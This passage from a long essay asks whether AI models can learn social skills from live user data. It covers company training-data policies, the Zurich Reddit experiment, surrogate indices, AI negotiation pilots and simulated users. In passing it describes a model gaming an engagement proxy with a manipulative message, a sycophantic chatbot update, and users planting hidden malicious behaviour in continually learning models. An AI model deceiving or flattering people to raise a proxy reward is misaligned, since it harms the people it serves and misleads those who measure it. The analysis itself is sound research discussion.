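| Fast, concise | 38% of 16 | 39% of 114 | 44% of 27 |
| Fast, detailed | 56% of 43 | 0% of 8 | 60% of 117 |

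The robot learned to speak at normal speed when rewarded for ratings, to avoid two of the detailed settings when rewarded for a proper ending, and to be either slow and brief or fast and detailed when rewarded for longer conversations. The gaps between the leading settings are too small to show which is best. With ratings as the reward, for example, the top two settings differ by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.

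Differences among visitors may also explain some of the differences between rewards, because the researchers tested the rewards on different floors and at different times instead of assigning them to visitors at random. They also ran 450 encounters with evenly spread settings, mostly on holidays, and a fast setting scored highest on all three measures. Fast, concise speech got a high rating in 74% of 76 encounters, though the robot had largely abandoned it after 16 tries when learning from ratings. Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because holiday visitors behave differently. If so, settings the robot learned on weekdays would not suit visitors on Sundays.

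### Fast updates still need many examples

The robot could learn something from 480 encounters because it had only six options. A language model has billions of weights, and updating them more frequently does not reduce the number of examples it needs. Cursor receives 25 to 33 million requests in the 1.5 to 2 hours that one Tab update takes. Composer's rewards are so noisy that Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress.

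A human mediator may change her approach after one bad session. If users report back as often as assumed earlier, an assistant updated every five hours would receive about 1,000 outcome reports per update, spread over hundreds of kinds of situations.

Frequent updates make each example more useful, because the data come from the current model or a very recent one. They also let a company correct a mistake the same day, but they can't make up for a shortage of examples.

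### How close continual learning is

Forecasts differ partly because people mean different things by continual learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2025 gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. Kokotajlo expected a clumsy version first, in which developers would fine-tune models on workplace data every week and later every day. Cursor already updates more often than that, but it hasn't shown that its models learn from a handful of examples as a new employee does.

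Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved satisfactorily in 2026, according to Transformer. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks it needs no special solution because larger versions of existing systems will learn in a way indistinguishable from human learning. In August 2026, Patel was still writing that continual learning did not yet work. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as largely static and proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model absorbs new facts with less forgetting. Douglas's prediction doesn't seem to have come true yet, unless a laboratory has kept its results private.

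Progress on social skills could be especially hard to see. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks for learning across tasks, which cover work such as programming, research and forecasting. None is designed to test whether a model gets better at dealing with people.

Companies also have reasons to keep weights fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that people trust a model partly because it works today as it did yesterday. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume that the model won't change. OpenAI's staff could chat with a new version before its release, but they could hardly do so properly every five hours. Patel therefore expects monthly or quarterly inspections to make more sense than checks before release. He also worries that users could plant hidden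 malicious behaviour in a model that learns from everyone. This is a serious concern, given how many people abused BlenderBot.

Patel predicts that continual learning would push companies to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it, and in that time a competitor could have been learning from the public. Customers would also find it harder to switch, because they would lose a model with months of experience of their business. He expects AI companies to offer discounts to firms that let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold their best models from firms that refuse.

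## Who may train on conversations and experiment on users

AI companies might have to offer firms such discounts because they generally don't train on business customers' conversations without permission. They usually do train on consumers' chats unless the consumers object, so their models can learn far more from personal conversations than from business ones.

### What happens to a consumer's chats

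In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and that four appeared to include children's chats.

Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt this default. It used to train on chats only if users had opted in. In August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that everyone on its consumer plans would have to make a choice about training to keep using Claude. Anthropic describes this as giving users control, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. Users could still control whether their chats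 were used for training after a July 2026 revision, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

The table compares four companies' rules for consumers. The entries for OpenAI and Google come mainly from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, both updated in March 2026.

| Company | Trains on chats by default | How a user can stop it | How long it keeps chats |
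|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Change a setting or use a temporary chat | Some indefinitely; temporary chats up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Users must choose | Change a setting or use an incognito chat | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Yes | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off |
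| Meta | Yes | No opt-out in the United States; an objection form in the EU | As long as Meta considers necessary |

In a PolitiFact comparison of the companies' rules, Briceño (2025) reports that Meta offers American users no opt-out. Meta says it adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis.

Opting out does not always keep a conversation out of training. If a user has turned training off but rates a reply, Google may use the rating and the last 24 hours of chats to improve its models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it. If a woman who has opted out gives a thumbs-down to a draft apology to her sister, the company may therefore keep and train on everything she wrote about her sister in that conversation.

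Opting out also doesn't undo earlier training. After someone opts out, Anthropic stops using their stored chats to train future models, but its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that the data remain in finished models and in training that has already begun.

Anthropic removes users' identities from their feedback and does not combine it with their other conversations. This protects users but prevents the company from learning whether well-rated advice worked. If a user gives a good rating to a draft message to her sister on Monday, then reports in a new chat on Thursday that her sister has stopped answering, Anthropic can't connect the report to the rating. Google similarly disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending the chats to outside reviewers.

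King and colleagues expect most users to leave the default alone, so opt-outs probably don't reduce the volume of data much, but they may change what it contains. Someone hiding an affair or preparing for a custody hearing has more reason to use a temporary chat than someone declining a wedding invitation. Private modes are also spreading. MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026) reported in May that Meta would introduce one over the following months. If people use these modes for their worst conflicts, the remaining data will make social life look easier than it is.

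### The missing business conversations

OpenAI excludes its business, enterprise, education and healthcare plans from training by default. Since March 2023 it has also excluded data sent through its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Organisations can opt in. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise don't cover Claude for Work, its government and education plans, or its API. In 2025 Google told customers of its Workspace office software that it would not train generative models on their Gemini chats. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it.

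Suppose a manager wants help with a dispute between two departments. OpenAI may train on the conversation if she uses a personal ChatGPT account with default settings, but if she uses her employer's enterprise plan, it may do so only if the employer has opted in. The enterprise conversation is probably more informative, because the firm's system can supply the earlier emails, the budget and the minutes of the meeting where the dispute started.

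The API exclusion removes another useful source of training data. A retailer's customer service bot may deal with thousands of angry people a day, and the retailer knows who accepted a refund and who cancelled their account. These outcomes are better labels than a thumbs-up. The retailer could use them to train its own model, but the developer whose model runs the bot doesn't receive them for training by default.

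Consumer data includes some work, because many people evidently take work problems to a personal account. Chatterji and colleagues classed about a quarter of consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025 as work-related, which is more than 600 million a day. But most of these messages can describe a negotiation from only one side.

The companies also exclude some material that could show the other person's side of a quarrel. Even when a consumer allows training, Anthropic doesn't use raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat. Many quarrels take place on Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger, but according to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta does not train its generative models on private messages between friends and family. The sister's reply becomes available for training only if someone shares it with the AI.

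Conversations between customers and businesses may be an exception. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), Meta said it expected to use people's chats with businesses that use its AI. A model could learn about complaints and haggling from these chats, but not how the business makes its decisions.

An AI company with a billion users has abundant data on individuals who want advice, but it would have to buy or negotiate access to data on much of the work of managing an institution. This weakens the argument from mass deployment where it most needs support. Reed expected the access problem when he argued that AI companies would have to win over one field at a time. The barrier is commercial rather than technical, but a firm in the middle of a lawsuit or a merger is unlikely to share its records, whatever discount it is offered.

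### What the law restricts

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. Google and Meta use "legitimate interests" as their basis for training on chats. This basis lets a company use data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Google does ask for consent before using voice and live video recordings to improve its services.

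People can object to processing on this basis, but regulators and companies don't always describe that right the same way. Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection authority, says in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that Europeans can object to training on their public posts but not on their conversations with Meta's chatbots. But a copy of Meta's objection form offers the right to object to both. Meta may have changed the form, or the authority may have misunderstood it. The authority also warns that an objection can't remove data from a model that has already learned from it.

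In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on data from public profiles. A court could weigh private conversations differently. A chat about a quarrel with a sister also contains information about her. She never agreed to this and probably doesn't know the chat exists, so in practice she can't object.

China may require more explicit permission. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction. The draft would have barred companies from training on users' interactions without separate consent, so a company would have had to ask about training specifically and couldn't have treated an unchanged default setting as permission. It would also have prohibited designing a service to replace human contact or make users dependent. The rules took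 effect in July 2026, and the final text may differ from the draft on these points.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, puts few limits on training for engagement. An early version would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing, but legislators dropped that requirement. The final law requires measures such as a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, for children, a reminder every three hours to take a break. A company can meet these requirements and still train its model to bring users back.

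### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. This went much further than testing versions of a chatbot on its own users. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, which creates a rare public record of which arguments persuaded people.

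The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts, to help tailor the argument to that person. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not agreed to take part.

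In a draft they later decided not to publish, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The comparison is weak because they did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters, and the human figure included low-effort comments. Personalised arguments did hardly better than generic ones. A model trained to imitate comments that had won deltas did worst of the three. Imitation had also added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

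The moderators complained that the researchers had manipulated people who came to the forum to talk to other people. Reddit condemned the experiment and threatened legal action, and the university gave the lead researcher a warning. Its ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The researchers replied that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that others could already use the same methods maliciously.

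Their point about realism is serious, since paid volunteers have little at stake. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion on a large scale without hiding bots in a forum. The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators for permission. If realism required a bot to pose as a rape survivor, the likely benefit was too small to justify the deception.

### What companies may do that universities may not

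Users of Meta AI or ChatGPT at least know that they are talking to a machine, and they have accepted terms of service. When Meta or OpenAI tests a new version, it doesn't normally ask each user for permission. A university researcher running the same test would usually need approval from an ethics committee, which might require consent or an explanation afterwards. In the United States, federal rules on human research apply mainly to studies that the government funds or conducts, so they don't cover ordinary product testing.

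In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of about 689,000 people's news feeds to see whether their own posts became happier or sadder. Two of the three researchers who published the results had ties to Cornell University. Cornell decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment.

There is a good case for letting companies run A/B tests. A company that releases a new model to everyone at once is also experimenting on its users, but it has no control group, so it may never find out what harm the model did. If OpenAI had measured sycophancy in its A/B tests of April 2025, it could have stopped the update while only a small share of users had it. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This objection is hard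 to defend if nobody knows which policy is better.

Objecting to an A/B test is easier to defend if the company has reason to think one version is harmful. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the sycophantic update before its release, and a bad chatbot can do more damage than a badly placed button. These tests can also include many vulnerable people. A trial on 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 12 million people. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for its users in 2025, that would be about 8,400 people. Detecting smaller gains requires larger groups, so a company that optimises its chatbot more finely has to experiment on a larger number of vulnerable people.

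Asking everyone for consent would not solve this, because people in a crisis may be the least able to judge the risk. A company could instead exclude people who show signs of crisis from tests, measure harm as well as engagement, and let outsiders decide when to stop a test. But if it excluded them, it would release the new version to vulnerable people without having tested it on any.

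## What live data leaves out, and where simulation is still needed

Even if every user let their conversations be used for training and every firm shared its records, a company could learn only from what people did, and only as fast as they did it. In simulation, a developer can invent a situation, run it a thousand times and discard the results. The table compares live data with simulation.

| | Live use | Simulation |
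|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real people, but usually one side of a dispute | Depends on the model playing the people |
| Volume | Billions of messages a day, mostly about common situations | As much as the developer will pay for |
| Speed | Seconds for a reaction, months or years for many outcomes | Years of events in minutes or hours |
| Repeatability | Nobody can rerun a conversation with the same person | The developer can restart from any point |
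| Safe failure | Real people bear the cost | Nobody gets hurt |
| Rare situations | Few cases, at unpredictable times | Any number, but hard to check for realism |
| Long sequences | Incomplete, and only for versions already in use | Complete, but errors accumulate |

Being able to repeat a conversation matters for working out why it succeeded. If someone's apology wins over their sister, nobody can go back and send her a different one to compare the results. *CharacterFlywheel* lists the lack of a controlled environment for testing with real users as one reason progress in social chat is hard to measure and replicate.

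### A year's wait for one round

A company that runs weekly tests can complete 52 successive rounds of improvement in a year. If the outcome takes a year to appear, it can complete only one. At an invented gain of 1% per round, the weekly tests would add up to

1.01^52 ≈ 1.68

or a 68% improvement, compared with 1%.

More users let a company run more tests at once, but don't shorten the wait. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a one-day workshop with 26 specialists, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A company could test 52 separate ideas in the same year and adopt all that worked, provided they didn't interfere with one another.

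Having more users doesn't help when each lesson depends on the last. For example, an assistant has to start asking what a quarrel was about before it can learn what to do with the answers, because no earlier version got them. If each lesson takes a year, two such lessons take two years, however many people use the assistant.

The best reply is to predict the late outcome from early ones, as cancer researchers do when they use tumour size to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early signs into one prediction:

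index = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early signs, and X is what the researchers knew about each person beforehand. The index, E, is the average long-term outcome among people with the same S and X. The researchers estimate it from older records that include the outcome. They then run a new experiment, wait only for the early signs, and compare the average index in the two groups.

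For example, a company might want to know whether two sisters are on good terms a year after a quarrel. Suppose its older records show that the chance is 20 percentage points higher if the sister answered within a day, and 40 points higher if the two spoke by phone within a week, with the other sign held fixed. A new version of the assistant raises the share of quick answers by 5 points and the share of phone calls by 3. The predicted effect on reconciliation is then

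0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 percentage points

and the company has its answer in a week.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places and applied it to the first eighteen months of data from Riverside, which gave a predicted effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those eighteen months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the early gains faded.

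With only three months of data, however, the index predicted 1.1 points, less than a fifth of the true effect. The researchers could tell that eighteen months was long enough, and three months too short, only because they already had the nine-year results. They therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. To start such a library for family quarrels, an AI company would have to wait a year or more for the first set of outcomes.

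### How training can break the prediction

The method rests on three assumptions. First, only the measured background variables may influence both who gets the new version and the outcome. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early signs must account for the new version's whole effect on the outcome, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. Third, the relationship between the signs and the outcome must be the same in the new experiment as in the older records, which they call comparability.

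Suppose the assistant drafts a message falsely hinting that the sisters' mother is ill. The sister who receives it phones within the hour, discovers the trick and stops trusting the sender. Both early signs have improved, but neither captures the damage to the relationship.

Few ordinary product changes would have this effect by accident. But a model trained to raise the index gets the same reward for a manipulative message as for an honest one that produces the same signs, and the manipulative one may produce them more reliably. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If people who clicked on informative ads often went on to buy, clicks will seem to predict sales well, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. A participant in the workshop gave another example, in which a platform finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. The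 platform might then start sending notifications every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without necessarily affecting day-60 activity.

Adding more signs makes the index harder to exploit. Athey and colleagues suggest counting time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks. The company could also re-estimate the index using outcomes from the new version, but it would have to wait another year for them. A surrogate index therefore lets a company run many quick rounds between corrections, but how often it can correct the index still depends on how long the long-term outcome takes to measure.

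Confounding can also bias the index. People with plenty of free time tend to use a service more this week and to stay with it longer, so the correlation in the records overstates how much extra use causes people to stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a company relying on such an index could increase short-term engagement while reducing long-term retention, which is called the surrogate paradox.

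Experience with ordinary product changes is more reassuring. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with the results after 63 days. It reports that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure looks slightly too high, because the paper also reports that 86.5% of the predictions and 79% of the final results were not significant, which would allow agreement in at most 92.5% of cases. Calling every test inconclusive would have matched the final result 79% of the time.

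Zhang and colleagues' figures for successful changes are more useful. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the early prediction, 79% had significant gains after 63 days and none was significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes with such gains. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed successes by running about 53% more tests, which the shorter duration would easily allow. But the 63-day average that the index had to predict included the first 14 days, and most social outcomes take much longer than two months.

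*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training because it used an index to choose a policy for targeting customers. After the first month, the effect estimated from the index was indistinguishable from the effect estimated from actual revenue over 18 months. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. An index can thus remain accurate under some optimisation, but choosing whom to target offers far fewer ways to exploit it than writing free text does.

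Most workshop participants thought that changes rarely have opposite effects in the short and long run. Sigerson and colleagues say such reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook, for example, removed some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

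Flattery is probably like clickbait in that people enjoy it at first and may regret it later. If so, early results would be most likely to reverse later in the conversations where a company most needs a reliable early sign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, though even a few such experiments can show whether an index works.

### Negotiators that see both sides

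Most of the conversations that AI companies train on show only one side of a dispute. But an AI that itself negotiates can record both sides' messages and the terms they agreed on.

Some companies already use AI in this way. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with them all. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that about 20% had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Walmart therefore invited about 100 of its smaller suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot from the company Pactum, and 89 took part.

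The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, or about 57 suppliers, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending involved. According to the trade conference ProcureCon, the pilot covered equipment and services such as shopping carts and fleet maintenance, not goods for resale. The published results don't include a comparison group of suppliers who negotiated with people, so they show that the chatbot could make deals, but not that it bargained better than a human buyer would have.

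Pactum now claims more than 50 large customers, including Honeywell, which has run over 2,500 automated negotiations. Pactum values its largest deal at $140.5 million. These are the company's own figures, but even a fraction of that activity would produce records of offers, counteroffers and signed prices, which consumer chatbots lack.

There is less evidence that the system learned to negotiate from these records. For the Walmart pilot, human buyers wrote practice scenarios that became structured scripts for the chatbot. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that the shipping company Maersk got better prices through its AI after more rounds with the same supplier. The system may have learned from those rounds, but the supplier may also have become more willing to make concessions as the relationship developed.

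The deals are also mostly routine. According to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), negotiations with strategic suppliers and over major contracts still require human judgement. A teaching case from Thunderbird, a business school at Arizona State University, describes difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers when AI handles the negotiations. A supplier who feels pressured may accept a lower price and later deliver late, so a record that ends when the contract is signed makes hard bargaining look better than it is.

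Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved a smaller market in which AI agents represented everyone. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents haggled for a week without human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

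Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and possessions but no exchange of goods. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than the Claude Opus 4.5 used elsewhere. This let Anthropic compare the same sale with different agents, which no ordinary market allows. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 in one version, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another. Across all items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

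Employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Training agents on users' satisfaction with these deals would therefore have taught them little about bargaining, even though the prices showed which agent was better.

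Pactum's and Anthropic's systems show that AI companies can sometimes observe both sides of a social exchange. But they mostly produced two-party deals over price, which involve little of the coalition-building needed to pass a housing bill.

### Two hundred rare negotiations

A situation that is rare in one person's life may come up often on a large service. If something happens to one user in a million each week, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would supply about 1,200 cases. Mass deployment can therefore provide many examples of, say, a dispute over a dead parent's dog, but not of events that are rare in the whole world, such as talks to merge two national airlines.

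Suppose a company manages to collect 200 comparable high-stakes negotiations. It assigns half to its current model and half to a new one, and about half of such talks normally succeed. With the sample-size formula used for the love-reaction trial, the smallest difference it could detect with 80% power is

√(2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 100) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. A new model that raised the success rate from 50% to 60% would be a great improvement, but the test would detect it less than a third of the time. To reliably detect a difference of 5 points, the company would need about 3,100 negotiations. Even Honeywell's 2,500 routine ones would only be enough to detect about 5.6 points, if the company had divided them equally between two versions and half had succeeded.

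Training a model is even harder than comparing models, because it requires working out which of hundreds of messages made the difference, not just which model did better. A merger may also have failed because of a regulator or a change in fuel prices.

The usual reply is that a model can learn most of what it needs from common situations. A person who has settled many pay disputes knows how to find out what the other side really wants, when to stay silent and how to let someone back down without embarrassment. These skills should be useful in a merger too. If they transfer, the model only has to learn what is specific to mergers from the 200 rare cases.

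Some indirect evidence supports this. Commercial models with no training specifically for persuasion persuaded people better than elite debaters did. Opus also bargained better than Haiku, though Anthropic doesn't mention in its account training either one specifically to haggle. General ability evidently helps with social tasks. But neither result shows that practice on everyday conversations carries over to rare and serious ones. Opus, for example, may owe its advantage to its size or to training on different material.

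Reed doubts that reinforcement learning transfers widely. He points to Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI developers and says an engineer may spend a week creating a task to correct one observed failure. He argues that if training on one task reliably improved many others, AI companies would not need to fix failures one at a time, and they would have shown better evidence of transfer by now. But he is inferring this from how companies behave, and they might buy such tasks even if transfer were fairly good, because correcting a known failure is still worth a week's work.

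Even closely related skills can differ, as changing opinions and getting signatures seemed to in the petition experiments. High stakes may also change which tactics work. In a routine supply deal, an early concession can save both sides time, but in a merger it might lead the other side to expect many more. A model trained on thousands of routine deals could therefore assign high confidence to the wrong tactic in a merger.

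### Learning from failure, and from people who adapt

Live data contains few examples of recovering from serious social mistakes, because a cautious assistant rarely makes them. A chess program can lose millions of games while it learns, but a developer can't let an assistant ruin millions of friendships to find out which offenses people forgive.

Companies sometimes make a product worse on purpose when the stakes are low, but few people would accept such an experiment on their marriage. Sigerson and colleagues recount how Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users less relevant results. These users first reworded their searches to complete the same task, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Microsoft could not have learned this by offering only good results.

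An assistant can also learn from failures that it didn't cause. Many users come to it after sending someone a furious message, and the company can randomly vary the advice they get about repairing the damage, as long as every version is sensible. This is probably the best use of live data here. It teaches the model about recovery, but much less about which early mistakes lead to disaster, because people who send furious messages may differ from those who don't in temper and in the history of their quarrels.

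In simulation, the assistant can make a mistake itself, see how the conversation goes wrong and try again from the same point. But simulated people may forgive too easily, and a model that practises on them may then learn that insults are harmless.

People also change their behaviour once they know what they are dealing with. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, suppliers without a current contract often suspect that a buyer is using automated negotiation only to pressure the current supplier. A supplier who believes this has little reason to make a serious offer. Similarly, a sister who has received three graceful apologies from the same chatbot may start to give them less weight.

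Live data has the advantage here because it records how people react now. A simulator trained on last year's conversations will still predict that people accept apologies they have since learned to ignore. But even a live test can mislead if it gives the new version to only a few people. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, but $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The goods in the two groups may have differed, but the gap fits the explanation that part of a good negotiator's advantage comes from facing a worse one. A test on 1% of users would measure that advantage, some of which would disappear once everyone had the new version.

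A developer could simulate a market in which everyone has the new agent, as Anthropic in effect did with Opus. The simulation would show how the agents treat one another, but it could not show how people would respond after a year of living with them, for example by refusing to deal with agents at all.

### Simulated users built from logs

Developers can combine logs and simulation by using the logs to build the simulator. The usual shortcut is to ask an ordinary assistant to play the user, but *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants do this poorly, and that better assistants do it worse. They are trained to be clear and helpful, whereas real users make vague requests, put in little effort and change their minds halfway through.

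Naous and colleagues instead trained user language models, which learn to write what the user types next. For example, given the stiff apology about the loan, such a model would learn to produce the user's complaint that the apology seemed to have been written by a lawyer.

The researchers report that their models matched human behaviour better than existing simulators did. GPT-4o scored 57.4% when these models played users who needed help with programming and mathematics, but 74.6% with the usual simulated users. A developer who had tested only with the usual ones would have considerably overestimated how well GPT-4o helps people.

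The evidence for realism has to come from the comparisons with human behaviour, not from a lower score alone, because a simulated user who typed nonsense would lower the score too. Programming and mathematics also have answers that a computer can check, but when a simulated user says that a conversation about her sister has helped, the developer has no evidence beyond the simulator's output.

A developer could use such a model to train an assistant on whole conversations, which Meta's character team avoided when it trained one reply at a time. The procedure might go as follows:

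1. The developer trains a user model on the user's side of real conversations, leaving out some people entirely.
2. The user model and the assistant hold new conversations from start to finish, and a reward model or some measured result scores each one.
3. Reinforcement learning then updates the assistant, which can now get credit for early questions that pay off only later.
4. The developer checks whether the user model still behaves like the people left out in the first step, then tests the new assistant on real users.
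5. If the simulation and the live test disagree, the developer retrains the user model on the new conversations before continuing.

The last two steps are essential because conversations change as the assistant is trained. The user model is trained on people's responses to the old assistant's replies and has to extrapolate to new ones. Reinforcement learning will favour replies for which the user model predicts too favourable a response, just as it exploits errors in a reward model. If the developer ranks ten versions of the assistant by simulation and a live test puts them in a very different order, the simulator is not yet good enough to train on.

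Errors also accumulate over a long conversation. If each simulated message has a 95% chance of being one that a real person might plausibly have sent, and the errors are independent, the chance that a conversation with 20 such messages contains no implausible one is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

A few odd messages may do no harm, but one implausible change of heart in a negotiation can make everything after it useless as practice.

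A simulator built from chatbot logs also models only the person at the keyboard. Simulating the sister requires conversations between people, and simulating a board meeting requires records of board meetings. Reed's experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, illustrates what can happen without such data. He enjoys preparing for weeks, but finds that his plans are useless within about five minutes because the game never develops as he imagined.

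### What to replace and what to calibrate

Live data can replace simulation when the reaction that matters comes quickly, from the user, in a situation that occurs often. A company with a billion users has little reason to simulate how people react to a warmer tone, a shorter answer or an ordinary draft of a birthday message. It can measure real reactions with an A/B test and get more trustworthy results within a week. The same applies to routine price negotiations, if the company that runs the negotiator keeps the results.

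For long negotiations, rival groups, rare events and deliberate failure, live data can only calibrate the simulation, which means measuring its errors so that the developer can correct for them. Suppose a simulator predicts that a new way of opening talks will raise the success rate by 8 points in ordinary disputes and by 12 points in disputes over closing a hospital. Live tests in ordinary disputes find a gain of only 5 points, so the simulator was 3 points too optimistic. Subtracting the same 3 points from the other prediction gives

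12 − 3 = 9 points

for hospital closures. This correction is right only if the simulator is equally optimistic about both kinds of dispute, and ordinary disputes can't show whether it is. The developer is again relying on transfer, this time of the simulator's errors instead of the assistant's skills.

The 200 high-stakes negotiations were too few to compare two similar models, but they are enough to test a simulator. The developer could give it the opening position in each case and have it predict whether the talks succeeded. If about half did, guessing would be right about half the time. A simulator that got 140 right would score 70%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so it would be very unlikely to have done that well by luck.

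The developer would have to test the simulator on negotiations absent from the underlying language model's training data, since the model might otherwise reproduce known outcomes instead of predicting them. That rules out most famous negotiations and makes the unpublished records of companies, unions and governments more valuable. Passing the test would only show that the simulator can predict what happened when people negotiated in their usual ways. Before relying on it to judge an untried tactic, the developer would still have to try the tactic in a few real negotiations, starting with ones where failure does little harm.
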